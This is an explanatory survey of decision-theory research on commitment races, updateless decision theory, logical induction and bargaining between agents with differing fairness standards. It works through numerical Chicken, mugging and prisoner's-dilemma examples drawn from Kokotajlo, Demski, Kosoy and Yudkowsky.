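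Let *p* be the chance that the other driver will see a commitment and yield. Otherwise, he has already committed to going straight. With the payoffs used so far, committing to go straight is worth

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100.

Now suppose the agent waits. If the other driver is uncommitted, they toss a fair coin to decide who goes straight, which is worth 2 to each on average. If the other driver is committed, the agent swerves and gets −1. Waiting is then worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, and committing is better when *p* is above 99/102, or about 0.971.

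The agent may also fear that if it waits, an uncommitted driver will commit first. If waiting always leads to −1, committing is better when *p* is above 99/105, or about 0.943.

| Chance that the other yields (*p*) | Commit | Wait, with a coin toss | Wait and be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −5.5 | 1.7 | −1 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 | 1.85 | −1 |
| 0.98 | 2.9 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

At 0.95, an agent will wait if it trusts the other driver to toss a coin, but will commit if it expects the other driver to exploit it. Fear of exploitation can therefore start a race to commit between agents that would both have been content with the coin toss.

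Suppose two agents each put *p* at 0.98. Both commit and lose 100. Each followed the best policy according to its prior, for an expected gain of less than 1 over waiting. DiGiovanni points out that agents may judge in advance that a conflict is worth risking, even though the conflict would leave all of them worse off. Two updateless agents that refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and their priors may not agree.

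Accurate priors would make such crashes rare. If more than 1 driver in 34 commits early, *p* is below 0.971 and committing isn't worthwhile. Rocks stop doing better than followers of Kosoy's ideal theory at the same limit. In a population that settles at that limit, fewer than one meeting in a thousand is between two committed drivers. Most of the danger comes from agents misjudging one another, which is more likely when they commit in a hurry.

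Agents that think alike have another reason to hold back. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the other driver's choice will mirror the agent's own, and that otherwise he will wait and yield. Committing is worth 5 − 105*s* and waiting is worth 2, so the agent should commit only if *s* is below 1/35, or about 3%. DiGiovanni doubts that agents can rely on such mirroring in general. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

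Both safeguards are much weaker when a conflict merely wastes the prize. In the demand game, suppose an agent can commit to demanding $9. It gets $9 if its counterpart yields and nothing if its counterpart has made the same commitment. If it waits instead, it gets $5 with a counterpart that would have yielded and $1 with one that has committed. If *p* is the chance that the counterpart would yield, committing is worth 9*p* and waiting is worth 1 + 4*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is above 20%. Two agents that each think the other has a 50% chance of yielding will therefore both demand $9 and get nothing. In this game, the chance that their choices mirror each other would have to be above 4/9, or about 44%, to deter them from committing.

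DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and thinks hawkish demands are unlikely to be the norm because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But an agent with unusual values may mind conflict much less than its counterpart, and so be willing to risk it.

### Why do people seldom race?

Threats, surrenders and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, so the argument might seem to predict too many of them. Kokotajlo replies, among other things, that people can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. If she could have made that commitment binding, it could have gone very badly. An artificial agent might bind itself simply by changing its code.

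*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make commitments as both a remedy and a danger. AI agents could use it to bind themselves to cooperate. But hackers could also make ransomware more effective by credibly promising to restore their victims' data, and several parties could make incompatible commitments.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided €12 in a version of the ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cared only about money should have committed to €10, because the proposer would then get €2 with or without a deal. Most responders committed to about half the total.

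In another treatment, both players could commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Theory predicted that proposers wouldn't commit, because they could wait and fit their offer to the responder's commitment. Proposers committed anyway, again to about half, and responders stayed even closer to half than before. In the later rounds of both treatments, pairs lost almost none of the money to disagreement, while pairs who played without commitments still lost a significant amount.

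So people don't always race to commit, even when they can. These players could bind themselves completely, and they used that power to insist on an even split. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the pattern best. The players also shared an obvious standard of fairness, which agents with very different origins may lack.

### When two agents define bullying differently

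Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither side sets out to exploit the other. Two artificial general intelligences think for a while about commitment races, and each then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But one counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

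Both solutions are standard answers to how two parties should share the gains from a deal. John Nash's, from 1950, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two gains. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose agents A and B can share 12 tonnes of fuel if they agree and get none if they don't. Each values every tonne equally. A has room for all 12 tonnes, but B's tank holds only 6.

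| | A gets | B gets | Product of gains | Share of the most each could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 6 | 36 | A 50%, B 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8 | 4 | 32 | A 67%, B 67% |

Both solutions are defensible, and they would both give A and B 6 tonnes each if B's tank were as large as A's. B's smaller tank doesn't change Nash's solution, because B can still take 6 tonnes. It changes the other solution because it halves the most B could get.

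If A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it asks for 8 tonnes and regards anything above 4 for B as bullying. If B uses the Nash solution, it asks for 6 and regards anything above 6 for A as bullying. Together they ask for 14 tonnes, 2 more than are available. Suppose each has committed to doing 50 tonnes' worth of damage to any bully. Then neither gets any fuel and each loses 50 tonnes' worth, when either could have ended the dispute by giving up 2 tonnes. Both are harmed, but neither is exploited, because nobody gains from the harm.

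The clash arises only when each agent holds the definition that favours it. If the two had held each other's definitions, A would have asked for 6 tonnes and B for 4, and some fuel would have been left over.

Committing early makes such a clash more likely. *Open-minded updatelessness* explains that an agent may commit before its prior includes important hypotheses, including ideas of fairness that its future counterparts hold. If A has never thought of Nash's solution, it has no reason to expect anyone with a 6-tonne tank to insist on filling it. A's estimate of *p* will be too high because it doesn't account for agents like B.

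### Can a blindfold end the race?

A commitment influences only those who learn of it, so some critics of the argument suggest that an agent can protect itself by refusing to learn what others have committed to. If one driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, she won't know whether the other has thrown out his steering wheel, so he gains nothing by doing it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out a wheel.

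But he can still see her. By putting on a blindfold in front of him, she commits herself to acting on her prior. If she thinks the chance that he will go straight is below 4.8%, she will go straight. If he knows this, he has to swerve, as he would if she had locked her steering wheel. If she thinks the chance is higher, she will swerve, and he can go straight and collect 5. When both wear blindfolds, they will crash if each is confident that the other will swerve.

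She could add a scanner that beeps if he swerves, which would let her avoid a crash at the last moment. But if he has a blindfold and no scanner, he can't respond to anything she does. If he is also confident enough to go straight, she has to give way. Each driver's best equipment depends on what the other has chosen, so they now have a reason to race over the choice of equipment instead.

When agents predict each other by reasoning, one can avoid learning what the other will do by declining to simulate it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this, but its author came to doubt that an agent could reliably avoid simulating its rival.

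### Can an agent commit early and add exceptions?

An agent might avoid the problems caused by committing too early by making its commitments conditional. For example, it could commit to going straight unless it learns something that would have changed its mind. Other agents would then have a reason to correct its mistakes, since doing so could release it from a commitment that harms them.

DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent some clashes if the agent can make its conditions credible. If A demands 8 tonnes only because it never thought of Nash's solution, a clause that lets it take account of new ideas could prevent a war with B. But A would still have an incentive to keep its demand independent of B's.

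Suppose a driver's policy is to go straight unless the other driver has committed to going straight. She gets 5 when the other driver yields, and she never crashes into a driver who has committed. But a driver who knows about the exception will commit, leaving her with −1. If both drivers have this policy, each is supposed to go straight exactly when the other doesn't, and their policies don't determine which of them it will be. If they drop the exception, they risk crashing again.

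A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* could not resolve a similar dilemma. Giving way to a program that always goes straight encourages opponents to become such programs, but if both agents refuse to give way, they will crash.

Finding the right exceptions also takes time, and meanwhile the agent may realise that a certain rival will threaten it whatever it does. If it adds an exception for that rival, it has given in. This is one case of a wider trade-off between learning and commitment. Yudkowsky proposes giving in to unfair demands just rarely enough that rivals don't gain by making them, and others have proposed a compulsory delay before commitments become binding.

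### What if flexibility or power matters more?

Binding oneself means giving up the chance to respond to whatever one learns later. An agent that really can do this should be more reluctant than people are to take an oath, since people can usually break theirs. In Chicken, suppose that keeping its options open is worth *f* to the agent. If waiting leads to a coin toss, committing is better only when

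*p* > (99 + *f*)/102.

When *f* is 1, the threshold rises from 0.971 to 0.980. When *f* is 3 or more, the agent never commits, because even a certain win is worth only 3 more than the coin toss. Flexibility gives less protection to agents that don't trust each other. An agent that expects others to exploit its waiting will commit when *p* is above (99 + *f*)/105, so *f* must be at least 6 to rule out commitment entirely.

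Agents that predict well can pick good commitments at less risk, but ignorance can be just as effective against a rival that yields, as it was for the human who demanded $9 from a superintelligence.

Another objection is that bargaining position matters much less than raw power. A victim won't concede more than it would lose if the threat were carried out, and a rival that could do it enormous harm is probably strong enough to take what it wants without making threats. On this view, threats matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than seizing them.

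This narrows the range of cases, but some of those left have very high stakes. The master in Parfit's story could destroy the island, but he still needed threats to make the slave work. Agents in distant parts of the universe may be unable to seize anything from each other but still able to threaten what the other cares about. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks they may well be, especially if agents with no contact can bargain by reasoning about each other.

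## Can an updateless agent keep learning without being manipulated?

An agent that commits early can't use what it learns later. If it stays flexible, a rival who knows how it responds to facts can arrange which facts it encounters. The agent faces this tradeoff because information can help it only by affecting its choices, and others can steer it through any information that affects them.

### Learning everything and using only some of it

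The trade-off applies to facts an agent calculates as well as to facts it observes. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the trillionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, she asks for $100. If it is 1, she pays $1,000, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. Before the agent calculates the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450, as it did with the coin. An agent that calculates the digit first and acts on the result will refuse to pay on a 0, so it gets nothing if the digit is 1.

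This seems to be a reason not to learn the digit. But the digit could be useful in other ways, for example if a quiz host asks for it. If the quiz were its only other use, the agent could resolve to calculate the digit when the host asks, give the answer and then forget it. But an agent usually can't foresee how a fact will be useful. Ignorance is also risky, because a predictor who calculates many digits before choosing one can always choose a 0. The agent should therefore insist on being the one to name the digit's position.

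Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't let an agent benefit from information while staying safe from manipulation. Suppose a driver in Chicken learns that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, and asks herself whether to ignore this. If she takes it into account when answering, she finds that she will lose 100 by ignoring it and only 1 by acting on it. So she acts on it, and a rival who foresees this will throw out his wheel. If she answers without using what she has learned, she is following an updateless policy and gains nothing from the information. She could first decide whether to use the information in answering, but that decision raises the same problem, as does any further step of this kind.

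### Does an updateless agent have to fear information?

Some defenders of updateless choice disagree, arguing that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant because it responds to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted. An agent that learns the digit is 0 and pays anyway has lost nothing by learning it. Information could harm such an agent only if someone punished it merely for knowing something, and the punisher would normally lose by doing so.

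This is right about what an updateless agent does with facts that its policy already covers. The agent can learn anything, and only has to decide which facts its actions should depend on. But that decision varies with its prior. An agent that thinks most drivers will yield lets its choice depend on few facts, while an agent that expects many committed drivers lets it depend on more. Two updateless agents with confident priors can therefore crash even if neither was afraid to learn.

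The defence also assumes that the agent has its policy ready before the information arrives. Finding the best policy takes calculation, and the results change the beliefs the agent uses to rank policies. To protect itself from these results too, the agent would need logical updatelessness, which means keeping its choice of policy independent of certain facts it learns by calculating.

### A secret the agent can't act as if it didn't know

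*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example of what logical updatelessness would have to achieve. An agent can take $5 or $10. It has worked out a secret bit, which a much more powerful predictor doesn't yet know and considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, as long as the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

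| Policy | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that acts on what it knows always takes the $10, because on a 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0, and on a 0 no reward is at stake. People who keep secrets face a similar problem. They may refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that a later refusal doesn't reveal that they have a secret.

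If the agent had seen the bit on a card, it could choose its policy using the beliefs it held before looking. But if it calculated the bit, it needs a description of what it believed before calculating, which ordinary probability theory doesn't provide. That theory treats an agent as certain of everything that follows from its beliefs, including every digit of pi.

### A market in mathematical statements

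In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative called logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a logical inductor prices mathematical statements as if they were stocks, while a slow deductive process reveals more and more theorems. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Computer programs act as traders and look for mispriced statements. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount.

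Before anyone calculates the trillionth binary digit of pi, the traders find no pattern to bet on, and a share in "the digit is 1" costs about 50 cents. After the calculation, the price goes to $0 or $1. So an inductor can reasonably be uncertain about a fact that its axioms already settle.

But an inductor has no prior to go back to. An ordinary probabilistic agent learns by ruling out possibilities that conflict with the evidence, and it can undo this by restoring them. An inductor's prices also change for other reasons, such as some traders getting richer and others going broke. It can return to an earlier day's prices, but then it loses everything it has worked out since, and its prices on the first days can be almost anything.

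One attempt to avoid this problem used a related design called universal inductors. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the attempt confused two kinds of uncertainty. The agent could be updateless about which set of axioms was true, but it needed to be updateless about the results of calculations.

Learning from a market can also destroy cooperation. Bets on what would happen if the agent took a certain action are called off if the agent doesn't take it, so a rich trader can keep their price wrong forever without losing money. The usual remedy is for the agent to occasionally try each action at random. Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict and copy it. The opponent can't foresee the random defections, so each defection earns the agent 5 instead of the 3 it gets when both cooperate.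 The agent learns that defecting pays and does it more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and eventually both defect and get 1 each.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski suggested a simpler way to get most of the expected benefits of logical updatelessness. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the new prices to the policy. It can therefore use everything it eventually works out, in the way that seemed best when it knew much less.

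In the mugging with the digit of pi, a short run leaves the digit's price at about 50 cents. By those prices a policy of paying has the higher expected value, so the agent adopts it and pays even after calculating that the digit is 0. The same method handles several other problems:

| Problem | What the agent must not know when it chooses | Policy it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi | The digit | Pay |
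| Agent Simulates Predictor | What the predictor expects | Take only the closed box |
| A creator runs the agent only if it would plant flowers, at some cost to itself | Whether it exists | Plant flowers |

It also resists XOR blackmail. A predictor who knows whether a rare disaster is about to strike the agent sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster is coming, or the agent will pay on getting the letter. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that no disaster is coming. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1%. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster and loses $990 on average, while one whose policy is to refuse gets it only when disaster is coming and pays nothing. The disaster is equally likely under either policy. An agent that chooses its policy before the letter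 arrives takes this into account, so it refuses.

It is less clear what happens when two such agents play each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, Demski thought each might cooperate slightly more often than it expected the other to, which would push both towards full cooperation. This isn't an equilibrium, because the other player gains by cooperating slightly less. Demski also expected the outcome to change a lot if the two agents chose their policies after different amounts of thought.

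### When should the agent stop and choose?

The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it should be updateless about. Suppose its beliefs are nonsense for the first two minutes, and it takes ten minutes to calculate the digit of pi. The agent can then choose its policy at any time between two and ten minutes. If the predictor instead picks a digit that takes one minute to calculate, no time works, because the agent will either already know the digit or still have nonsense beliefs.

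The theory doesn't tell the agent when to stop. Demski regarded the choice as a real trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay in muggings on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. A commenter wrote that an AI that is too updateless may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents. Demski called the method a dirty trick that gives little insight, though it solved more problems at once than any other such trick.

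One problem it doesn't seem to solve is Troll Bridge. The agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. The agent could cross safely at any other time, yet it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to disaster.
2. Then I would expect the worst from crossing, so I would cross only as an experiment.
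3. The troll blows up the bridge during experiments, so crossing would indeed lead to disaster.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, I can then prove the statement itself.

From then on the agent stays off the bridge. Choosing its policy earlier only delays this, as long as the time it spends choosing grows with its total thinking time. The troll can keep the agent from a safe option by punishing only its experiments, without having to threaten it or harm it when it crosses normally.

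### How much should evidence count?

A better theory might let an agent overcome poor early beliefs without losing the benefits of commitment. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this aim with another version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor tosses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. She asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Before the toss that counts, she lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

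What the agent should do with this evidence depends on how she decides whether to pay:

- If she asks what the agent would have done after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, *q*. Paying is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q* dollars, so it should pay only when *q* is below 10/11.
- If she averages over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should always pay. Even if the practice tosses make heads almost certain, a policy of paying after such tosses costs about $10 each time they occur. It also raises the agent's chance of a reward in all the other cases, which is worth $50 on average.

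An updateless agent behaves as if it had learned from the evidence exactly when the predictor's own reasoning takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way, ignoring them only when it has a good reason to. Its terrible initial beliefs would then matter much less.

They don't yet know how to build such an agent. One obstacle is that thinking doesn't come divided into separate observations, so it isn't clear what a policy should respond to. They suggest that it could respond to the agent's entire state of belief, meaning the full list of the inductor's prices. But a statement that lists all those prices is longer than any the inductor has priced, so the inductor has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the prices to such long statements. Demski says that an earlier version of updateless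 decision theory (UDT) for logical inductors, developed with Martín Soto, was not very good.

### Can a rival exploit an open mind?

An agent's early beliefs may also leave out a possibility that it only thinks of later. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with this case. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, then follows the policy that is best by that prior, rather than simply adding the new idea to its current beliefs. A closed-minded agent sticks to its old policy. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people behind the idea added that an agent may also revise its prior after rethinking how to set priors.

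The main example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor predicts her policy and chooses his best response to it. A crazy predictor goes straight whatever her policy is.

Suppose Alice knows that the predictor could be normal or crazy, and puts the chance that he is crazy at *c*. If her policy is always to go straight, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is −10*c*. If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, both kinds go straight and she gets −1. Going straight is better when *c* is below 10%.

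Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight and is sure that he will swerve. Then she sees him going straight and realizes he may be crazy. If she is open-minded, she works out what value of *c* she should have started with. She might treat the two kinds as equally likely, or consider how evolution or some other process produces such drivers. She doesn't count his going straight as evidence for a higher *c*. If she settles on 50%, her old policy was worth −5 from the start and swerving was worth −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, she goes straight, even though a crash may now be likely.

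A normal predictor who knows all this can exploit it by going straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors. Merely thinking of them is enough to make her swerve. She gets −1, but if she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

She could protect herself by keeping to her old policy whenever a revision would let someone exploit her in this way. The cost depends on how common crazy predictors are:

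| Chance of a crazy predictor, by the revised prior | Open-minded policy | Average | Average if she always goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Go straight | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | Swerve | −1 | −2 |
| 50% | Swerve | −1 | −5 |

The post shows that the two properties can conflict, because in some problems others can exploit the policy that is best by the revised prior. It favors that policy anyway and accepts some exploitation. By the revised prior, this is worthwhile for Alice, who gives up 1 to normal predictors to avoid losing 10 to crazy ones.

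However, the bargain can hurt Alice if her revised prior is inaccurate. Suppose that only 1% of predictors are actually crazy, but Alice settles on 50% because she treats every kind she has heard of as equally likely. She now loses 1 in every game, whereas she would have lost an average of 0.1 by always going straight. A rival can manipulate an agent that sets priors this way by choosing which possibilities to mention. If Alice knows of one kind that responds to her policy and he mentions one crazy kind, she gives the crazy kind a probability of 50%. If she had also thought of nine more kinds that respond to her policy, she would give it 1/11 and go straight. Alice is much harder to manipulate if she bases her prior on how such drivers come about, because then it doesn't depend on how many kinds she can list.

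An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded, because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily than one that may change with new ideas. Fixing its policy would therefore make its commitments more effective. This brings back the pressure to commit early that open-mindedness was supposed to relieve.

### Paying every week for the same coin

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, August 2024) defends open-minded updatelessness on different grounds, arguing that an ordinary updateless agent may never learn which problem it faces. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that kept paying in this world. By the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so it pays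 forever. After two years it has given away more than $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows doesn't exist.

Demski's other example concerns Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents for behaving updatefully everywhere else. Suppose an agent's prior gives this world a 1% chance, and the agent faces an ordinary mugging on Earth. A policy of paying is worth $450 on Earth, or $445.50 when weighted by the 99% chance of Earth. If the lizards' reward is more than $44,550, refusing, as an updateful agent would, has the higher expected value under the prior. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even though it has every reason to think the lizards are imaginary.

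An agent could avoid this by starting with a prior that leaves out such worlds, but it needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. A broad prior contains many strange worlds, and each can influence what the agent does here without existing.

Demski considers, as one remedy, having the agent update late. The agent would always follow the policy that is best according to its beliefs at some earlier time, and that earlier time would keep moving forward. Suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it had at half its present age, and learns the result of the coin toss when it is ten weeks old. It pays for ten weeks and stops when it is twenty weeks old. The predictor would have foreseen this and paid the agent $100,000 if the coin had landed the other way, so the agent still gets a large part of the benefit of being updateless.

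A patient rival could exploit the delay, though. Suppose the agent and a rival have $10 to split each week. Starting when the agent is ten weeks old, the rival demands $9, although it could get $5 by asking for an even split. The agent refuses for ten weeks, which costs the rival $50. It then treats the demand as a settled fact and accepts $1. The rival now gets $4 a week more than an even split would give it, so after 13 more weeks it is better off overall. The agent can slow this down by updating later, but then it also keeps paying for old coin tosses longer. Demski offers late updating mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and doesn't endorse it as a strict requirement of rationality.

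Demski's strongest argument for some learning is that people don't know their own priors exactly. Suppose we are building an updateless AI and want it to use our prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to find out which is right. If it weighed the two equally forever, the wrong candidate might lead it to do something catastrophic by the standards of the right one. We would want it to learn which prior is ours and use that one. The same reasoning applies to us, since we are also still working out which prior to use.

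### Would an agent keep its own policy?

Defenders of full updatelessness answer that any compromise is unstable. An agent that learns even a little more than its prior recommends will sometimes wish it had bound itself in advance, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as a more updateless agent. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had shown that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself either.

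Demski, Hsia and Rapoport supplied such results the following year. They say that a property of an agent tiles if the agent has no reason to change it over time. Their proof for UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, assumes that a policy's success depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, there is then an equally good one that behaves identically without any rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

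Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made. They also prove a result for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, under stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must know its own decision rule, and it must judge the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew what they were. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

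Later work tries to weaken these assumptions. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own calculations, instead of treating self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces perfect foresight with errors that average out to zero as the agent learns. That argument still needs an extra assumption about how the agent's decisions relate to one another, unless the agent accepts a policy that may not be the best or keeps exploring, which the troll at the bridge punishes.

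All these theorems measure success by the agent's own beliefs. An agent that trusts a bad prior will see no reason to change, even if everyone it meets is profiting from its mistakes. The theorems therefore leave open how much an agent should learn.

### Letting the hypotheses bargain

In November 2025 Demski made a more concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats choosing a policy as a negotiation between them. If the negotiation fails, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback.

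Suppose an AI knows that humans value either puppies or rainbows, thinks each equally likely, and will soon find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If only the real universe counts, an ordinary updateless AI makes whichever humans turn out to value, for an average of 95. But people may also care about what happens in universes that might have existed. If they care about those just as much, the sums change:

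| Policy | Worth if humans value puppies | Worth if humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless AI now always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies. Demski's method guarantees at least 90 under the puppy hypothesis, because the fallback would give that much. No other policy is better under both hypotheses, so the AI makes what humans turn out to value.

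One commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct in this example, since the humans don't care which universe the rainbows are in. Demski agreed that it would be correct if the even odds described what people want. But if the odds describe people's uncertainty about what they want, Demski argued, the bargain would serve their true values better, whatever those are. Demski also admitted that two exactly opposed hypotheses can block every improvement on the fallback. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so the product of the gains can't be above zero unless some gains are negative. As a commenter noticed, two negative gains also have a positive product, so the method has to rule out policies that are worse than the fallback for everyone.

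How well the method resists rivals depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. Suppose Alice bargains between "the predictor is normal" and "the predictor is crazy". Her fallback is to swerve when he goes straight, which gives her −1 under either hypothesis. Going straight instead would give her 1 more under the first and 9 less under the second, so the bargain fails and she always swerves, however rare crazy predictors are. Every normal predictor can therefore exploit her. If she treats the two possibilities as parts of one hypothesis, she again compares average payoffs, and goes straight when fewer than 10% of predictors are crazy.

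Demski's 2026 essay *Coherent Care* treats updatelessness as a matter of degree. An agent is fully updateless if it puts all its uncertainty into a single hypothesis, and fully updateful if it divides that uncertainty finely enough among many. Demski considers the need for a prior a disadvantage of UDT, because causal and evidential agents can choose using only their present beliefs. The essay suggests that an agent might keep a prior alongside its present beliefs and revise both.

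### Agents that ask for a lot and come down slowly

Kosoy is more optimistic about her learning agents, which start with high demands and lower them as experience rules out their more hopeful hypotheses. In comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she explains that they reach a deal as soon as some group of agents can guarantee all its members what they demand. Those agents then fix their strategies, while the others keep lowering their demands.

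Kosoy first said that such agents reach efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. While answering Dai's questions, she found that this was true only under certain conditions, and set out what she now expected:

- Every agent eventually gets at least what it could guarantee for itself whatever the others did. In Chicken, this is the −1 it can secure by swerving.
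- If one outcome is best for everybody, the agents find it.
- Two players reach an efficient outcome if they take about the same time to come down from their highest demand to what they can guarantee themselves.
- Three or more players may fail to do so, even if they are identical and the game treats them all alike, because different groups can form and exclude the rest.

In Dai's three-player prisoner's dilemma, identical agents all cooperate. If one comes down much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three come down at very different speeds, all three may defect.

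A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why the slower agent gains. Two players play many times, so they can agree that one will defect in some rounds. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players start by demanding an average payoff of 5 per round, and each lowers its demand at a steady rate until the two demands are compatible.

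| How much faster one player comes down | Slower player's average | Faster player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast | 3 | 3 |
| 3 times as fast | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 times as fast | 4.3 | 1 |
| More than 6 times as fast | 1 | 1 |

The faster player concedes more before they reach a deal, so the deal favours the slower player. But the faster player can always get 1 by defecting. If its demand falls to 1 while the slower player is still demanding more than 4.3, the faster player stops bargaining and defects, and the slower player can do no better than defect too.

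An agent therefore wants to lower its demands more slowly than its opponent, but not so slowly that the bargain fails. If agents can also learn how fast to lower their demands, Kosoy says, they face a game much like Chicken, where bargaining slowly is the equivalent of going straight. She expects two identical learners to settle on lowering their demands quickly. An agent can still gain by being stubborn at this second level of learning, so her design limits the damage from stubbornness but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

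Dai found parts of this plausible but stayed sceptical, having often seen new problems appear just when a philosophical question seemed close to an answer. Dai also thought an arbitrary choice of prior would be unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that a prior has to be partly subjective, because agents with different priors tend to do well in different kinds of universe.

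## Can an agent concede to unfair demands without rewarding them?

An agent that always gives in to unfair demands will face more of them, but one that never gives in will lose heavily whenever a rival won't back down. Yudkowsky has proposed that the agent give in some of the time, but rarely enough that its rival would have done better, on average, by asking for a fair share.

### Both sides have to do worse

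Yudkowsky's first version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), involved no chance. Two players who can read each other's programs play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player discovers that the other will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as she cooperates in all four. She would get 9 and he would get 14.

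This is better for her than 8, but if she accepts it, anyone who can read her program will offer her nothing else. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse but needn't settle for 8 each. Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that 11 for her and 13 for him would be fair. If she accepted that, others would have a reason to skew their ideas of fairness in their own favor. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because he would have got 12 from the split she considers fair. He can accept it too, because she gets less than the 11 he thinks she deserves.

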